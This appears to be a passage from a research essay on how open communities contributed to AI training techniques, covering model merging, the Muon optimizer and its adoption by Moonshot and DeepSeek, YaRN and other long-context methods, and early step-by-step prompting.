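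Contaminated models could still be good. Several users preferred go-bruins to other small models for dialogue and humour, though one who liked it estimated that its true average score was about 66, not 75.

Selection inflated scores even without contamination. If people make thousands of merges and keep those with the highest public scores, some of those they keep will have scored well because their errors happened to fall outside the test.

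Hugging Face replaced all six tests on its leaderboard in June 2024. Its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explained that the old tests had become too easy and that some models showed signs of contamination. It also noted that several highly ranked models had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging. Some models moved by as many as 59 places under the new tests, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. Companies had made all ten of the top models in the first new ranking, but Hugging Face had started with a hand-picked list, so most hobbyist merges had not yet been evaluated.

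### Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics model

Better evidence for merging came from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) merged one Japanese model with two English mathematics models, WizardMath and Abel, to get a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. All three were fine-tuned from Mistral 7B.

An evolutionary algorithm chose the settings for a merge that combined DARE and TIES. It tried a batch of settings, scored each merged model on 1,069 mathematics problems translated into Japanese, and chose the next batch near the settings that had worked best. After 1,000 trials, the team tested the best merge on 250 other problems. An answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

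| Model | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 |
| Abel | 30.0 |
| TIES with standard settings | 4.4 |
| DARE and TIES with standard settings | 35.2 |
| Best parent after fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 43.2 |
| Evolved merge | 52.0 |
| Evolved merge with extra layers stacked on | 55.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4 | 78.8 |

The stacked version combined layers from the evolved merge and the Japanese parent, again in an arrangement the algorithm had found. A model stacked with a standard recipe scored zero.

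In a separate version of the experiment, adding eight models with no relevant skill to the pool of parent models lowered the merged model's score from 50.0% to 40.8%.

### Can a merge do anything new?

Sakana's merged models solved some problems that all three parent models had failed, even though a merged model gets no training of its own.

No parent model had both the Japanese and the mathematics that those problems required. The Japanese model could read the questions but was poor at mathematics, and the mathematics models were weak in Japanese. The scoring rule lowered the mathematics models' scores further, because it gave no credit for a correct number explained in English. The merged model's ability to solve the problems was new, but its Japanese and mathematics came from the parents.

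Nearly all the merge's training signal came from its parents, but the 1,069 problems used in the search also provided some. The table gives a rough estimate of their contribution. With standard settings, DARE and TIES beat the best parent by 5.2 points, or 13 problems out of 250. The search added another 16.8 points, or 42 problems. It adjusted only six numbers, two for each parent, which can store very little mathematical knowledge, so it more likely found a balance that let the parents' existing skills work together. Fine-tuning a parent on the same problems produced a lower score, even though fine-tuning can change billions of weights.

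Yu and colleagues found that they could delete 90% of the changes from fine-tuning with little effect, but deleting even 10% of a model's full weights ruined it. They concluded that the knowledge comes from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly unlocks it. If so, merging models fine-tuned from the same ancestor combines several ways of using that ancestor's knowledge. The Japanese parent is a partial exception, because its developers had pretrained it further on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text.

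None of this advanced frontier capability. Sakana's best merge narrowly beat GPT-3.5 in Japanese mathematics but was far behind GPT-4. On general Japanese tasks, the evolved merge with 7 billion weights averaged 70.5, between two Japanese models ten times its size that scored 68.3 and 71.5. That was remarkable for so little computing, but it was mainly a gain in efficiency. Outsiders can also merge only models whose weights they have, so if the best models are closed, only their owners can merge them.

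### Merging whatever is available

Akiba and colleagues chose parents with complementary skills. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested merging without that selection, which is a closer test of the hope that a community's scattered work will add up. They collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights, merged them in various combinations and ran 16 standard tests on the results.

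Only about a quarter of the fine-tuned versions beat their ancestor on average. Merging all 12 versions of an ancestor by task arithmetic, the oldest of the six methods tested, beat the ancestor every time, by an average of 1.0 percentage points. For three of the four ancestors, the merge also beat the best single fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned versions therefore contained scattered improvements that merging could combine, but the combined gain was small.

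Newer methods mostly did worse. TIES gained 0.1 points, though Hitit and colleagues scaled the changes down to a tenth, which kept the merged model close to its ancestor. Two methods designed to mathematically separate the models' skills lost 2.4 and 5.4 points. These methods assume that each model has a distinct speciality, but the public models often overlapped or conflicted.

Evidence on larger models is thinner. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) tested merging on Google's PaLM models with up to 64 billion weights, less than a tenth of the size of the largest open-weight models. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) proposed a formula relating a merge's performance to the size and number of the models merged. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), found both promise and limitations in this work.

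### Who developed merging and who uses it

Academics, often working with companies, developed the basic methods. Hobbyists mostly contributed by trying them on a huge number of models.

| Technique | Developed by |
|---|---|
| Model soups | Three universities with Google and Meta |
| Task vectors | University of Washington, Microsoft and the non-profit Ai2 |
| TIES | University of North Carolina, IBM and MIT |
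| DARE | Alibaba |
| Evolutionary merging | Sakana AI |
| Layer stacking | Hobbyists and the developers of MergeKit |

Hobbyists had also shown that merging was useful for image models before it caught on for language models. Akiba and colleagues report that, for some time, the most popular versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were merges made by enthusiasts.

Some companies use merging when they train their own models. Upstage in South Korea and 01.AI in China built SOLAR-10.7B and Yi-9B by stacking layers and then training the enlarged model so that the layers could adapt to one another. Frankenmerging also starts by stacking layers, but the similarity doesn't prove that either company took the idea from hobbyists. Hitit and colleagues also cite Cohere, which merged specialist versions of its Command A model, and a team behind IBM's Granite models, which merged models with different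 training objectives to make a teacher for distillation. Cohere's merged model kept much of the specialists' ability but did not surpass them.

These companies are not at the frontier, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish too little about their training to show whether they also merge models. A large developer would have good reason to try, since it produces many related versions of each model and has the data to test every combination. But it could also combine them by distillation, as Moonshot did with its nine Kimi K3 specialists, although that takes more computing.

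## The Muon optimizer: from a public speed contest to trillion-parameter models

Muon changes pretraining, the stage that open communities can least afford, whereas distillation, merging and reinforcement learning all start from a pretrained model. Keller Jordan and several online collaborators developed it in autumn 2024 for a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In April 2026 DeepSeek released a model with 1.6 trillion weights that it had trained mostly with Muon. This is the best-documented case of a community method being used in training runs close to the frontier, though researchers disagree about how much computing it saves.

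### What an optimizer does

After a model processes a batch of text, software calculates how the model's error would change if each weight rose slightly. These numbers are the gradient. An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into changes to the weights.

AdamW has been the standard optimizer for about a decade. For each weight it keeps two running averages: m, the average gradient, also called momentum, and v, the average squared gradient. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rule is:

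new weight = weight − η × (m / √v) − η × λ × weight

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size for weights with large gradients and weights with small ones. The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero so that none grows too large.

AdamW applies this rule to each weight separately. But most of a language model's weights belong to matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. The effect of a matrix depends on all its weights together. It stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are called its singular values. In language models, the momentum matrix usually has a few large singular values and many small ones, so a few directions dominate each update. Jordan suspected that the directions with small singular values also mattered for learning.

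Muon therefore makes all the singular values roughly equal. For a weight matrix W with gradient G and momentum M, each update has three steps:

1. M ← μM + G, where μ is usually 0.95
2. O = the orthogonal matrix nearest to M
3. W ← W − ηO

An orthogonal matrix is one whose singular values are all 1. Suppose the momentum matrix has two rows, (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05), so its singular values are 10 and 0.1. Applying it as the update would strongly change how the model responds when both inputs rise together, but barely change how it responds when one rises and the other falls.

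- **AdamW:** If the gradients have been steady, the rule divides each entry by its own size, so all four entries become 1. The singular values of the result are 2 and 0, and the weak direction has vanished.
- **Muon:** The nearest orthogonal matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both singular values are 1, so the model learns equally in both directions.

### Finding the nearest orthogonal matrix cheaply

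The exact calculation is far too slow to repeat at every update. Muon uses an approximation called Newton-Schulz iteration. It divides M by its overall size to get a matrix X, then usually repeats this step five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

The coefficients are a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. The step consists almost entirely of matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly. Its effect is to replace each singular value s with as + bs³ + cs⁵. The singular values from the example change as follows:

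| | Started at 10 | Started at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| After dividing by overall size | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Step 1 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Step 2 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Step 3 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Step 4 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Step 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

One value was 100 times the other at the start, and after four steps they are almost equal. They never settle at exactly 1, but Jordan's group found by experiment that anything between about 0.7 and 1.1 worked well enough, so they chose coefficients that raise small values quickly.

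### The speed contest

In May 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and other contributors published a training run that matched the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, after 45 minutes on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, turned this into a speed contest open to anyone. Contestants must use the same chips and reach a loss of 3.28 on web text that the model has not seen, which means giving the correct next fragment of text a typical probability of about 1 in 27. They must repeat the run enough times to show that the result isn't luck. They may not change the training or test text, but almost everything else is allowed.

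Orthogonal updates predate the contest. David Carlson and colleagues tried them on other kinds of network in 2015, using slower calculations and no momentum. Shampoo, an optimizer that researchers at Google published in 2018, keeps running statistics on the rows and columns of each gradient matrix. If it uses only the current gradient instead, its update becomes the orthogonal matrix nearest to that gradient. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse analysed this link in 2024 and suggested calculating Shampoo's updates with Newton-Schulz iteration. Bernstein sent a draft to Jordan, who says it prompted the experiments that led to Muon. Jordan's group applied momentum before making the matrix orthogonal, tuned the iteration's coefficients and showed that the calculation worked with fast, low-precision arithmetic.

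Muon's first appearance, on 4 October 2024, cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. A week later, improvements to it brought the time down to 22.3. By 2026 the record stood at 1.23 minutes, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient*. The contest's history gives a rough idea of how much of the fall came from Muon:

- **Introducing and improving Muon:** 31.4 / 22.3 = 1.41 times as fast.
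- **Sharing Muon's calculations among the eight chips:** 15.2 / 13.1 = 1.16 times as fast.
- **Both together:** 1.41 × 1.16 = 1.63 times as fast.
- **The whole fall in the record:** 45 / 1.23 = 37 times as fast.

Other changes therefore account for a factor of about 22. Contestants modernised the model's design, had it process shorter stretches of text early in training and made the code more efficient. Some of these changes suit only a tiny model. AI agents have recently joined the contest, and in June an automated effort described by Wang (2026) cut the record from 79.7 to 77.3 seconds. Prime Intellect found that agents tuned optimizers well but needed to draw new ideas from records set by people.

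Muon itself also improved after 2024. *NorMuon* added a separate step size for each neuron, which contestants later adopted. Robert Gower, David Persson, Noah Amsel and their collaborators developed Polar Express, which calculates the best coefficients for each Newton-Schulz step instead of using the same three throughout. The Simons Foundation, whose Flatiron Institute employs Gower, calls Polar Express one of Muon's key components in its article. Its effect on the record was small, though. Larry Dial, one of the contestants, estimated in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* that it saved about one second, while the estimates for all the changes on his list add up to 28 seconds.

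The contest was better evidence for Muon than an ordinary paper would have been. Researchers often claim that a new optimizer beats AdamW after comparing it with a badly tuned AdamW. In the contest, anyone who could tune AdamW to work as well as Muon could have taken the record by switching back, since AdamW needs less calculation per update. Seven researchers set the next 12 records, and all of them kept Muon. But this showed only that Muon worked for a model of 124 million weights trained for a few minutes.

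### What Moonshot had to add

Jordan also tested Muon on a model with 1.5 billion weights, which reached the level of the largest GPT-2 in 10 hours instead of 13.3. His group did not know whether Muon would work for much larger models, on large clusters of chips or in fine-tuning. At Moonshot, Liu, Su and colleagues addressed all three questions in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025).

They found that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more text. When they trained a model with 800 million weights on 100 billion fragments of text, the original Muon learned faster at first, but some weights grew too large. Adding AdamW's weight decay solved this, and Muon then finished ahead of AdamW.

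The second problem was that Muon's step size depended on the shape of the matrix. In an orthogonal matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical entry has a size of 1/√max(A, B). A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 therefore gets changes of about 1/64 per weight, and one of 4,096 by 16,384 gets changes of about 1/128. Moonshot cancelled this difference and matched the typical size of AdamW's updates:

W ← W − η(0.2 × √max(A, B) × O + λW)

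With this change, developers could reuse learning rates that they had already tuned for AdamW, which made Muon much easier to try.

The third problem was dividing the work among chips. AdamW handles each weight separately, so a thousand chips can each update a small piece of a matrix, but Muon needs the whole matrix in one place. Moonshot wrote and published code that gathers the pieces, calculates the update and keeps only the part each chip needs. The code also uses less memory than AdamW, because Muon stores one running average per weight instead of two.

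Researchers disagreed about whether this would remain practical for the largest models. Jordan had estimated that Muon would add only 0.5% to the calculations needed to train Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. *Dion* (2025) replied that this assumed no duplicated work, whereas chips running Moonshot's code repeated many of one another's calculations. Better engineering has since largely settled the dispute. When Nvidia trained Kimi K2's design on 256 chips, using Muon reduced the useful work per chip from 1,051 to 1,029 trillion operations a second, a loss of about 2%. The loss was about 4% on a smaller model.

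### From Kimi K2 to DeepSeek-V4

Moonshot first used Muon for Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, and then for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion. K2 used a variant called MuonClip, which stops the model's attention scores from growing too large. Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5.

DeepSeek followed with V4 on 24 April 2026. Its model card lists Muon among the design's key innovations (DeepSeek, 2026). The larger version, V4-Pro, was trained on 33 trillion fragments of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits Jordan's group and Moonshot, and reports faster and more stable training with Muon.

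The details of DeepSeek's optimizer confirm that it builds on the work of Jordan's group and Moonshot. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), DeepSeek runs ten Newton-Schulz steps, and the first eight use the coefficients Jordan's group published (3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315). The last two use different coefficients to bring the singular values very close to 1. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), DeepSeek also kept Moonshot's correction for the shape of the matrix, but with a factor of 0.18 instead of 0.2. It didn't use Moonshot's clipping or Polar Express, which recalculates the coefficients at each step.

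By August 2026, Muon had become common among leading models whose developers disclose their optimizer. *On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) reports that the highest-scoring of these models all used AdamW, Muon or a variant of Muon, with Muon and its variants clearly overrepresented.

Much less is known about the closed laboratories. Jordan now works at OpenAI, which suggests the company valued this kind of research but doesn't show that it trains its models with Muon. Amsel told the Simons Foundation that Microsoft Research and developers of "frontier-scale" models use Polar Express, but the article doesn't name the models. DeepSeek placed V4-Pro three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. Muon has therefore reached models near the public frontier, but no public evidence shows it helped train the most capable one. A closed laboratory could also have developed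 something similar in secret, since Google's researchers had published Shampoo years earlier.

### How much computing does Muon save?

Moonshot compared Muon with AdamW on five models with 399 million to 1.5 billion weights. Muon reached the same loss with about 52% of the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9, which Moonshot rounds to 2. Moonshot then trained two versions of Moonlight on the same 1.2 trillion tokens, one with each optimizer. The Muon version scored 37.2% on HumanEval, a programming test, against 29.3% for the AdamW version. The two were nearly level on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and the AdamW version scored about two points higher on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

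*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gain. The Stanford group tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately, compared them on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, and published its code and training runs through the Marin project. The fastest optimizers all treated weights as matrices. Their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times for the smallest models to 1.1 times for the largest.

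If a pretraining run costs $100 million with AdamW, a twofold efficiency gain from Muon would save $50 million and a 1.1-fold gain would save about $9 million, before subtracting the small cost of Muon's extra calculations.

Wen and colleagues blame many inflated results on weak baselines. They made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe for training small models. A new optimizer compared with the original recipe could therefore appear to double training speed without being better than AdamW. This explanation fits Moonshot's study less well, because Moonshot had searched for good AdamW settings and reused them for Muon.

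The amount of training text is a more likely cause. Moonshot used about 22 to 26 tokens per parameter, close to the amount that produces the best model for a fixed compute budget. Developers often train on far more text than that, because a small, heavily trained model is cheaper to run. The gain of 1.1 comes from models that Wen and colleagues trained on eight times the compute-optimal amount. Muon was the best optimizer with less text, but two other matrix-based methods, Kron and SOAP, overtook it when models were trained on that much.

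They also warn against comparing models partway through training, because the ranking can change as the learning rate falls. Moonshot's comparison of the two Moonlight versions has this weakness, because it used checkpoints from about a fifth of the way through a planned run of 5.7 trillion fragments, before the learning rate had finished falling.

Moonshot's own results also suggest that the gain shrinks with scale. Liu and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss of each optimizer, where C is the training compute:

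- **Muon:** loss = 2.506 × C^−0.052
- **AdamW:** loss = 2.608 × C^−0.054

AdamW's loss falls slightly faster than Muon's as compute grows. If the curves held, the share of AdamW's compute that Muon needs would rise by about 9% with every tenfold increase in compute, for example from 52% to 57%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights for each fragment, so its pretraining took about 10²⁵ FLOP, or 28,000 times as much as Moonshot's largest experiment. At that scale Muon would need about 77% of AdamW's compute, a 1.3-fold gain. This extrapolates very far beyond the experiments, and the rounding of the exponents alone could put the gain anywhere from 1.1 to 1.6.

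### Larger models and larger batches

The best evidence that the advantage holds in larger models comes from Nvidia. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 to 72 billion weights on up to 3 trillion fragments of text, and Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. But the team transferred learning rates between optimizers by matching the size of their updates, a shortcut that Wen and colleagues consider unfair. The result is therefore stronger evidence that Muon has an advantage than of how large that advantage is.

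The gap was clearest with large batches. A batch is the text that a model processes before each update. Larger batches let a developer spread the work over more chips and finish with fewer updates, but beyond a certain size the model learns less from each fragment. In Nvidia's experiments, AdamW got worse with very large batches, while Muon and SOAP remained effective with batches of up to 100 million fragments. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from the company Essential AI, had already found that when batches were large, models learned more from the same text with Muon than with AdamW.

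Large batches are especially useful for mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4. If each fragment goes to 8 of 256 experts, a batch of 100 million fragments gives each expert only about 3 million. The parts of the model that process every fragment receive all 100 million, so the optimizer has to handle very different amounts of data at once.

Batch size may also explain why another benchmarking study, by Semenov and colleagues, found that two improved versions of AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues point out that the most carefully tuned experiments in that study used batches of 100,000 fragments or fewer, while their own used at least 400,000. A hobbyist with one or two chips might therefore gain little from Muon, even though it came from a hobbyist contest. A company with tens of thousands of chips might value finishing sooner more than saving FLOP.

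The theory behind Muon is less settled than its practical use. Do and colleagues proved that on a very simple problem, Muon fails to reach the best solution for almost every batch size, however long it runs, though larger batches can make the remaining error as small as desired. *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026) describes the behaviour of the version companies use, with approximate steps and weight decay, as an open problem. Neither point conflicts with Muon's success in practice, because developers stop training long before a model reaches the best possible solution.

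### A possible disadvantage after fine-tuning

Developers choose an optimizer for its pretraining loss, but the models people use have also been post-trained. To examine what happens after pretraining, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, pretrained nearly 600 models with 30 to 600 million weights and fine-tuned them in about 29,000 runs on mathematics, music and general instructions. They measured how well each model learned the new task and how much it forgot.

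Muon always gave a lower pretraining loss than AdamW. It was also better after fine-tuning when the models had been pretrained on little text, but with enough text AdamW overtook it by learning the new task better and forgetting less. On one mathematics dataset, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at only 10 for the largest, which is less than developers normally use.

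Li and colleagues think the reason is how resistant a model's predictions are to change. To measure this, they take the score of the correct next word, subtract the average score of the wrong ones and divide by the spread of the wrong scores. If the correct word scores 10 and the wrong words average 4 with a spread of 2, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio means fine-tuning is less likely to push a wrong word to the top. Models trained with Muon had a higher ratio than those trained with AdamW after training on little text, but a lower one after training on a lot.

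If the trend continued to large models, AdamW could be the better choice for most of them. But the largest model in the study had less than a two-thousandth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights, and fine-tuning on one narrow dataset is a poor stand-in for a leading laboratory's post-training. And when Moonshot fine-tuned both versions of Moonlight, the one that used Muon throughout beat the one that used AdamW throughout on all four tests, including by 68.0% to 64.6% on school mathematics. Moonshot didn't measure forgetting, though, and it tried far fewer settings. Settling the question would require comparing two large models after full post-training, which only a well-funded developer could afford.

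Switching optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning is a more immediate problem for open communities, because they mostly adapt existing models. When Moonshot fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Muon did slightly worse than Adam on three tests and four points worse on school mathematics. Li and colleagues also found that models pretrained with AdamW did better when fine-tuned with AdamW. A hobbyist who modifies an older open-weight model therefore has little reason to use Muon.

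### Who originated what

Academics and Google's researchers supplied most of the mathematics, but Jordan and the other contestants were the first to turn it into an optimizer that displaced AdamW. They worked out which parts of the older methods to keep, made the calculation fast enough and tested the result where anyone could try to beat it. The first record-setting run with Muon took less than 25 minutes on eight chips, or about 3.3 chip-hours, so contestants could test many ideas. This is close to what Sernau had predicted in the leaked Google memo, where he described cheap, rapid experiments as the main strength of open communities.

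Moonshot then did work that the contestants could not have afforded. Without weight decay and the correction for matrix shape, Muon's advantage might have faded in larger models, as it did in Moonshot's first tests. The contestants could not have seen this problem in a model of 124 million weights, and even after they published the method, a company with a large cluster had to fix it. Other researchers were adding weight decay to Muon at about the same time, so the fix would probably have appeared anyway, but someone still had to pay for the trillion-parameter run that proved it worked.

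Muon therefore meets a demanding standard for a community contribution. Outsiders published it first, companies adopted it under its original name, and it still works in models with more than a trillion weights. If a closed laboratory uses it in the best available model, it is also a frontier advance. The gain at that scale is probably modest, perhaps 10% to 40% more training for the same compute, but it saves a company far more money than the contest cost.

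## Longer context, prompting and image control: other candidate inventions

Muon's history is easy to trace because contestants published dated code with every record. For other inventions credited to open communities, it is harder to establish who published first, what was new, what earlier work they drew on and which large developers adopted them. Hobbyists have a strong claim to some methods for handling longer texts and a weaker one to step-by-step prompting. In image generation, university and company researchers did much of the work that people credit to the community.

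### Why models fail on long texts

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Meta's first LLaMA had a window of 2,048 tokens, about three pages.

The limit comes partly from how the model represents word order. When a transformer predicts the next token, it compares a list of numbers for the current token, called the query, with a list for each earlier token, called a key. The better they match, the more attention the earlier token gets. This comparison ignores order, so developers have to add information about position. The method most of them use is rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Jianlin Su and colleagues at the Chinese company Zhuiyi published in 2021. It groups the numbers into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow and rotates it:

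angle = position × b^(−2d/D)

D is the length of the list, which is 128 in LLaMA. The 64 pairs are numbered d = 0 to 63, and b is a constant called the base, normally 10,000. If the query is at position 900 and the key at 880, the match depends only on the difference of 20. The arrows turn at different speeds, like the hands of a clock. The fastest completes a turn every 6.3 tokens and distinguishes neighbouring words, while the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens.

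In a window of 2,048 tokens, the slowest arrow covers less than 4% of a turn. At position 8,000 it points in a direction that never occurred in training. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on prediction using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. LLaMA's perplexity rose from about 7 to over 1,000 on texts twice as long as its window. More than 10,000 batches of ordinary fine-tuning on longer texts extended the usable window only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

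### Two groups find the same fix

In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev, who was training a model called SuperHOT, published a simple solution on a blog. Dividing every position by four makes the window four times as long, because position 8,000 then gets the angles of position 2,000, which the model has already learned. Chen and colleagues at Meta had developed the same method, now called position interpolation. They learned of the blog post just before releasing their paper and acknowledged it as concurrent work.

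Meta ran tests at a scale that a hobbyist could not afford, on models with up to 65 billion weights and with as many as 128 A100 chips. After 1,000 training steps, the smallest LLaMA had a perplexity of 6.77 on books with a window of 32,768 tokens, compared with 7.20 for the original model and window. The team also proved that the bound on attention scores is about 600 times smaller for positions that fall between known ones than for positions beyond the window.

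Anthropic offered a version of Claude with a 100,000-token window in May 2023 but did not explain how it worked. Kaiokendev and Meta therefore contributed a public method for something a closed laboratory could already do.

### A formula posted on Reddit

Position interpolation slows the rotation of every arrow equally, including the arrows that help the model tell neighbouring words apart. With a fourfold extension, the fastest arrow turns 14 degrees from one token to the next instead of 57, which makes it harder for the model to tell which word came first.

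Within days of Meta's paper, a Reddit user called bloc97 suggested changing the base instead. The idea came from neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory, which implies that networks struggle to learn fine detail if their inputs lack fast-changing components. NTK-aware scaling leaves the fastest arrow alone and slows the others progressively. If s is the extension factor, the new base is:

b′ = b × s^(D/(D−2))

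For a fourfold extension with D = 128:

b′ = 10,000 × 4^(128/126) = 10,000 × 4.089 ≈ 40,900

Bloc97 showed that a three-line code change let the smallest LLaMA process 4,096 tokens with little degradation and no further training. Bloc97 reported deriving the formula over lunch and having no resources for fine-tuning, and credited SuperHOT as the inspiration.

The formula slows some of the middle arrows by less than the full factor, so they still reach unfamiliar angles. As a result, NTK-aware scaling did worse than position interpolation after fine-tuning, though it did better on models without further training. Users also had to find the best base by trial and error. In bloc97's test, the method needed a setting of 8 to match an ordinary fourfold extension.

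### YaRN

Bloc97 soon proposed a correction in a GitHub pull request, while another Reddit user, emozilla, posted a version that adjusts the scaling as a text grows. The two were Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research, which began as a volunteer collective and later became a company. With co-authors including a researcher at EleutherAI and the University of Geneva, they combined the correction with a further change. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, count how many turns each arrow makes within the original window:

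- **More than 32 turns:** leave the arrow's speed unchanged.
- **Less than one turn:** slow it by the full extension factor.
- **In between:** use a mixture of the two speeds.

The table applies each method to LLaMA with a fourfold extension. It shows how many tokens an arrow needs for one turn.

| Arrow | Original | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 6.3 | 25 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
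| Middle (d = 32) | 628 | 2,513 | 1,271 | 2,062 |
| Slowest | 54,410 | 217,640 | 217,640 | 217,640 |

YaRN also makes attention more selective. It multiplies both queries and keys by 0.1 × ln(s) + 1, where s is the factor by which the context is extended. For a fourfold extension, the multiplier is 1.14, which scales up the scores that compare queries with keys by about 30%. Peng and colleagues chose this formula by fitting it to experiments on LLaMA models.

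They extended the context window of Llama 2's smallest version from 4,096 to about 128,000 tokens in 384 A100 chip-hours, which would cost less than $800 at $2 an hour. Meta had used 640 chip-hours to reach 16,000 tokens with a model of the same size. The models had trained only on passages of up to 64,000 tokens but still predicted text well at twice that length.

Peng and colleagues wrote that YaRN had "no downsides" compared with position interpolation, and their results mostly support this. But extending a model's window with YaRN still lowered its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. The first LLaMA fell from 35.7% to 30.0% when they extended its window 16-fold. With position interpolation it fell to 25.9%, close to random guessing, and with the earlier correction, which lacked the attention change, it fell only to 32.7%. The two Llama 2 models, extended 16-fold and 32-fold, lost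 between one and four points, so the loss depends on the model and how far its window is extended.

### Which developers adopted it

DeepSeek's use of YaRN is especially well documented. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company extended the model's context window from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000, using 1,000 training steps for each stage. It kept YaRN's limits of 1 and 32 turns and its attention formula, which leaves little doubt about where the method came from. The batch sizes imply that the whole extension used about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion used in pretraining. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, also lists YaRN for DeepSeek-V2 and R1.

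Alibaba adopted the Reddit methods even earlier. Its first Qwen model used emozilla's version, and Qwen2 combined YaRN with a technique that splits long texts into chunks, according to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024). For Qwen3, Alibaba trained with a higher base to reach 32,000 tokens and used YaRN and chunking to reach 128,000, according to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025). *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) says that Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 lack "native YaRN support". Both accounts can be true if Alibaba applied YaRN only when running the finished models. Ai2, by contrast, used YaRN when training Olmo 3.

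The closest link to a frontier laboratory is OpenAI's use of YaRN in its open-weight gpt-oss models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that YaRN gave them a context window of 131,072 tokens, and that the larger model came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's commercial reasoning models, on several tests. The release shows that OpenAI considered YaRN good enough for a serious model, but not that its closed models use it. OpenAI might have chosen a public technique to avoid revealing its own.

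It is harder to tell whether Meta got the idea from the open community. Meta raised the base to 1 million in Code Llama in August 2023 and called this "adjusted base frequency". Peng and colleagues count it as NTK-aware scaling, but Meta's researchers could have reached the idea themselves, as they had with position interpolation.

The gpt-oss models also contain a feature that resembles a proposal from a personal website. Attention normally has to divide 100% of its weight among the available tokens, even if none is relevant. In 2023 the programmer Evan Miller suggested adding 1 to the denominator of the formula:

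weight of token j = exp(score j) / (1 + sum of exp(score) over all tokens)

With two irrelevant tokens that each score −5, the normal formula gives each 50% of the attention, while Miller's gives each less than 1%. OpenAI replaced the 1 in Miller's formula with a number that the model learns, and compared the result to Miller's "off-by-one attention" and to separate research on "attention sinks". DeepSeek later used the same learned version, and *DeepSeek-V4* credits OpenAI and the attention-sink research for it. Miller's influence is plausible, but harder to establish than YaRN's.

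By 2026 the main obstacle to longer windows was the computing resources they required. DeepSeek trained V4 on passages that grew from 4,000 to a million tokens. To make such a window practical, it compressed the stored information about earlier tokens, merging every 4 tokens into one entry in some layers and every 128 in others. This cut memory use to about 2% of that of a common design. V4 still uses RoPE, but these savings came from a company's work on attention.

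### Did AI Dungeon players discover step-by-step reasoning?

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game that gave the public early access to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 often failed at multiplication when asked for an immediate answer. According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, players and other early users discovered in July 2020 that the model could do better if they set up a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. Gwern, an independent writer who publicised the trick at the time, says that EleutherAI and several academic groups later rediscovered it.

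Writing out the steps helps because it replaces one hard prediction with several easier ones, but the model still has to get every step right. If it gets each of five steps right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem 59% of the time. At 99% per step, it solves the whole problem 95% of the time.

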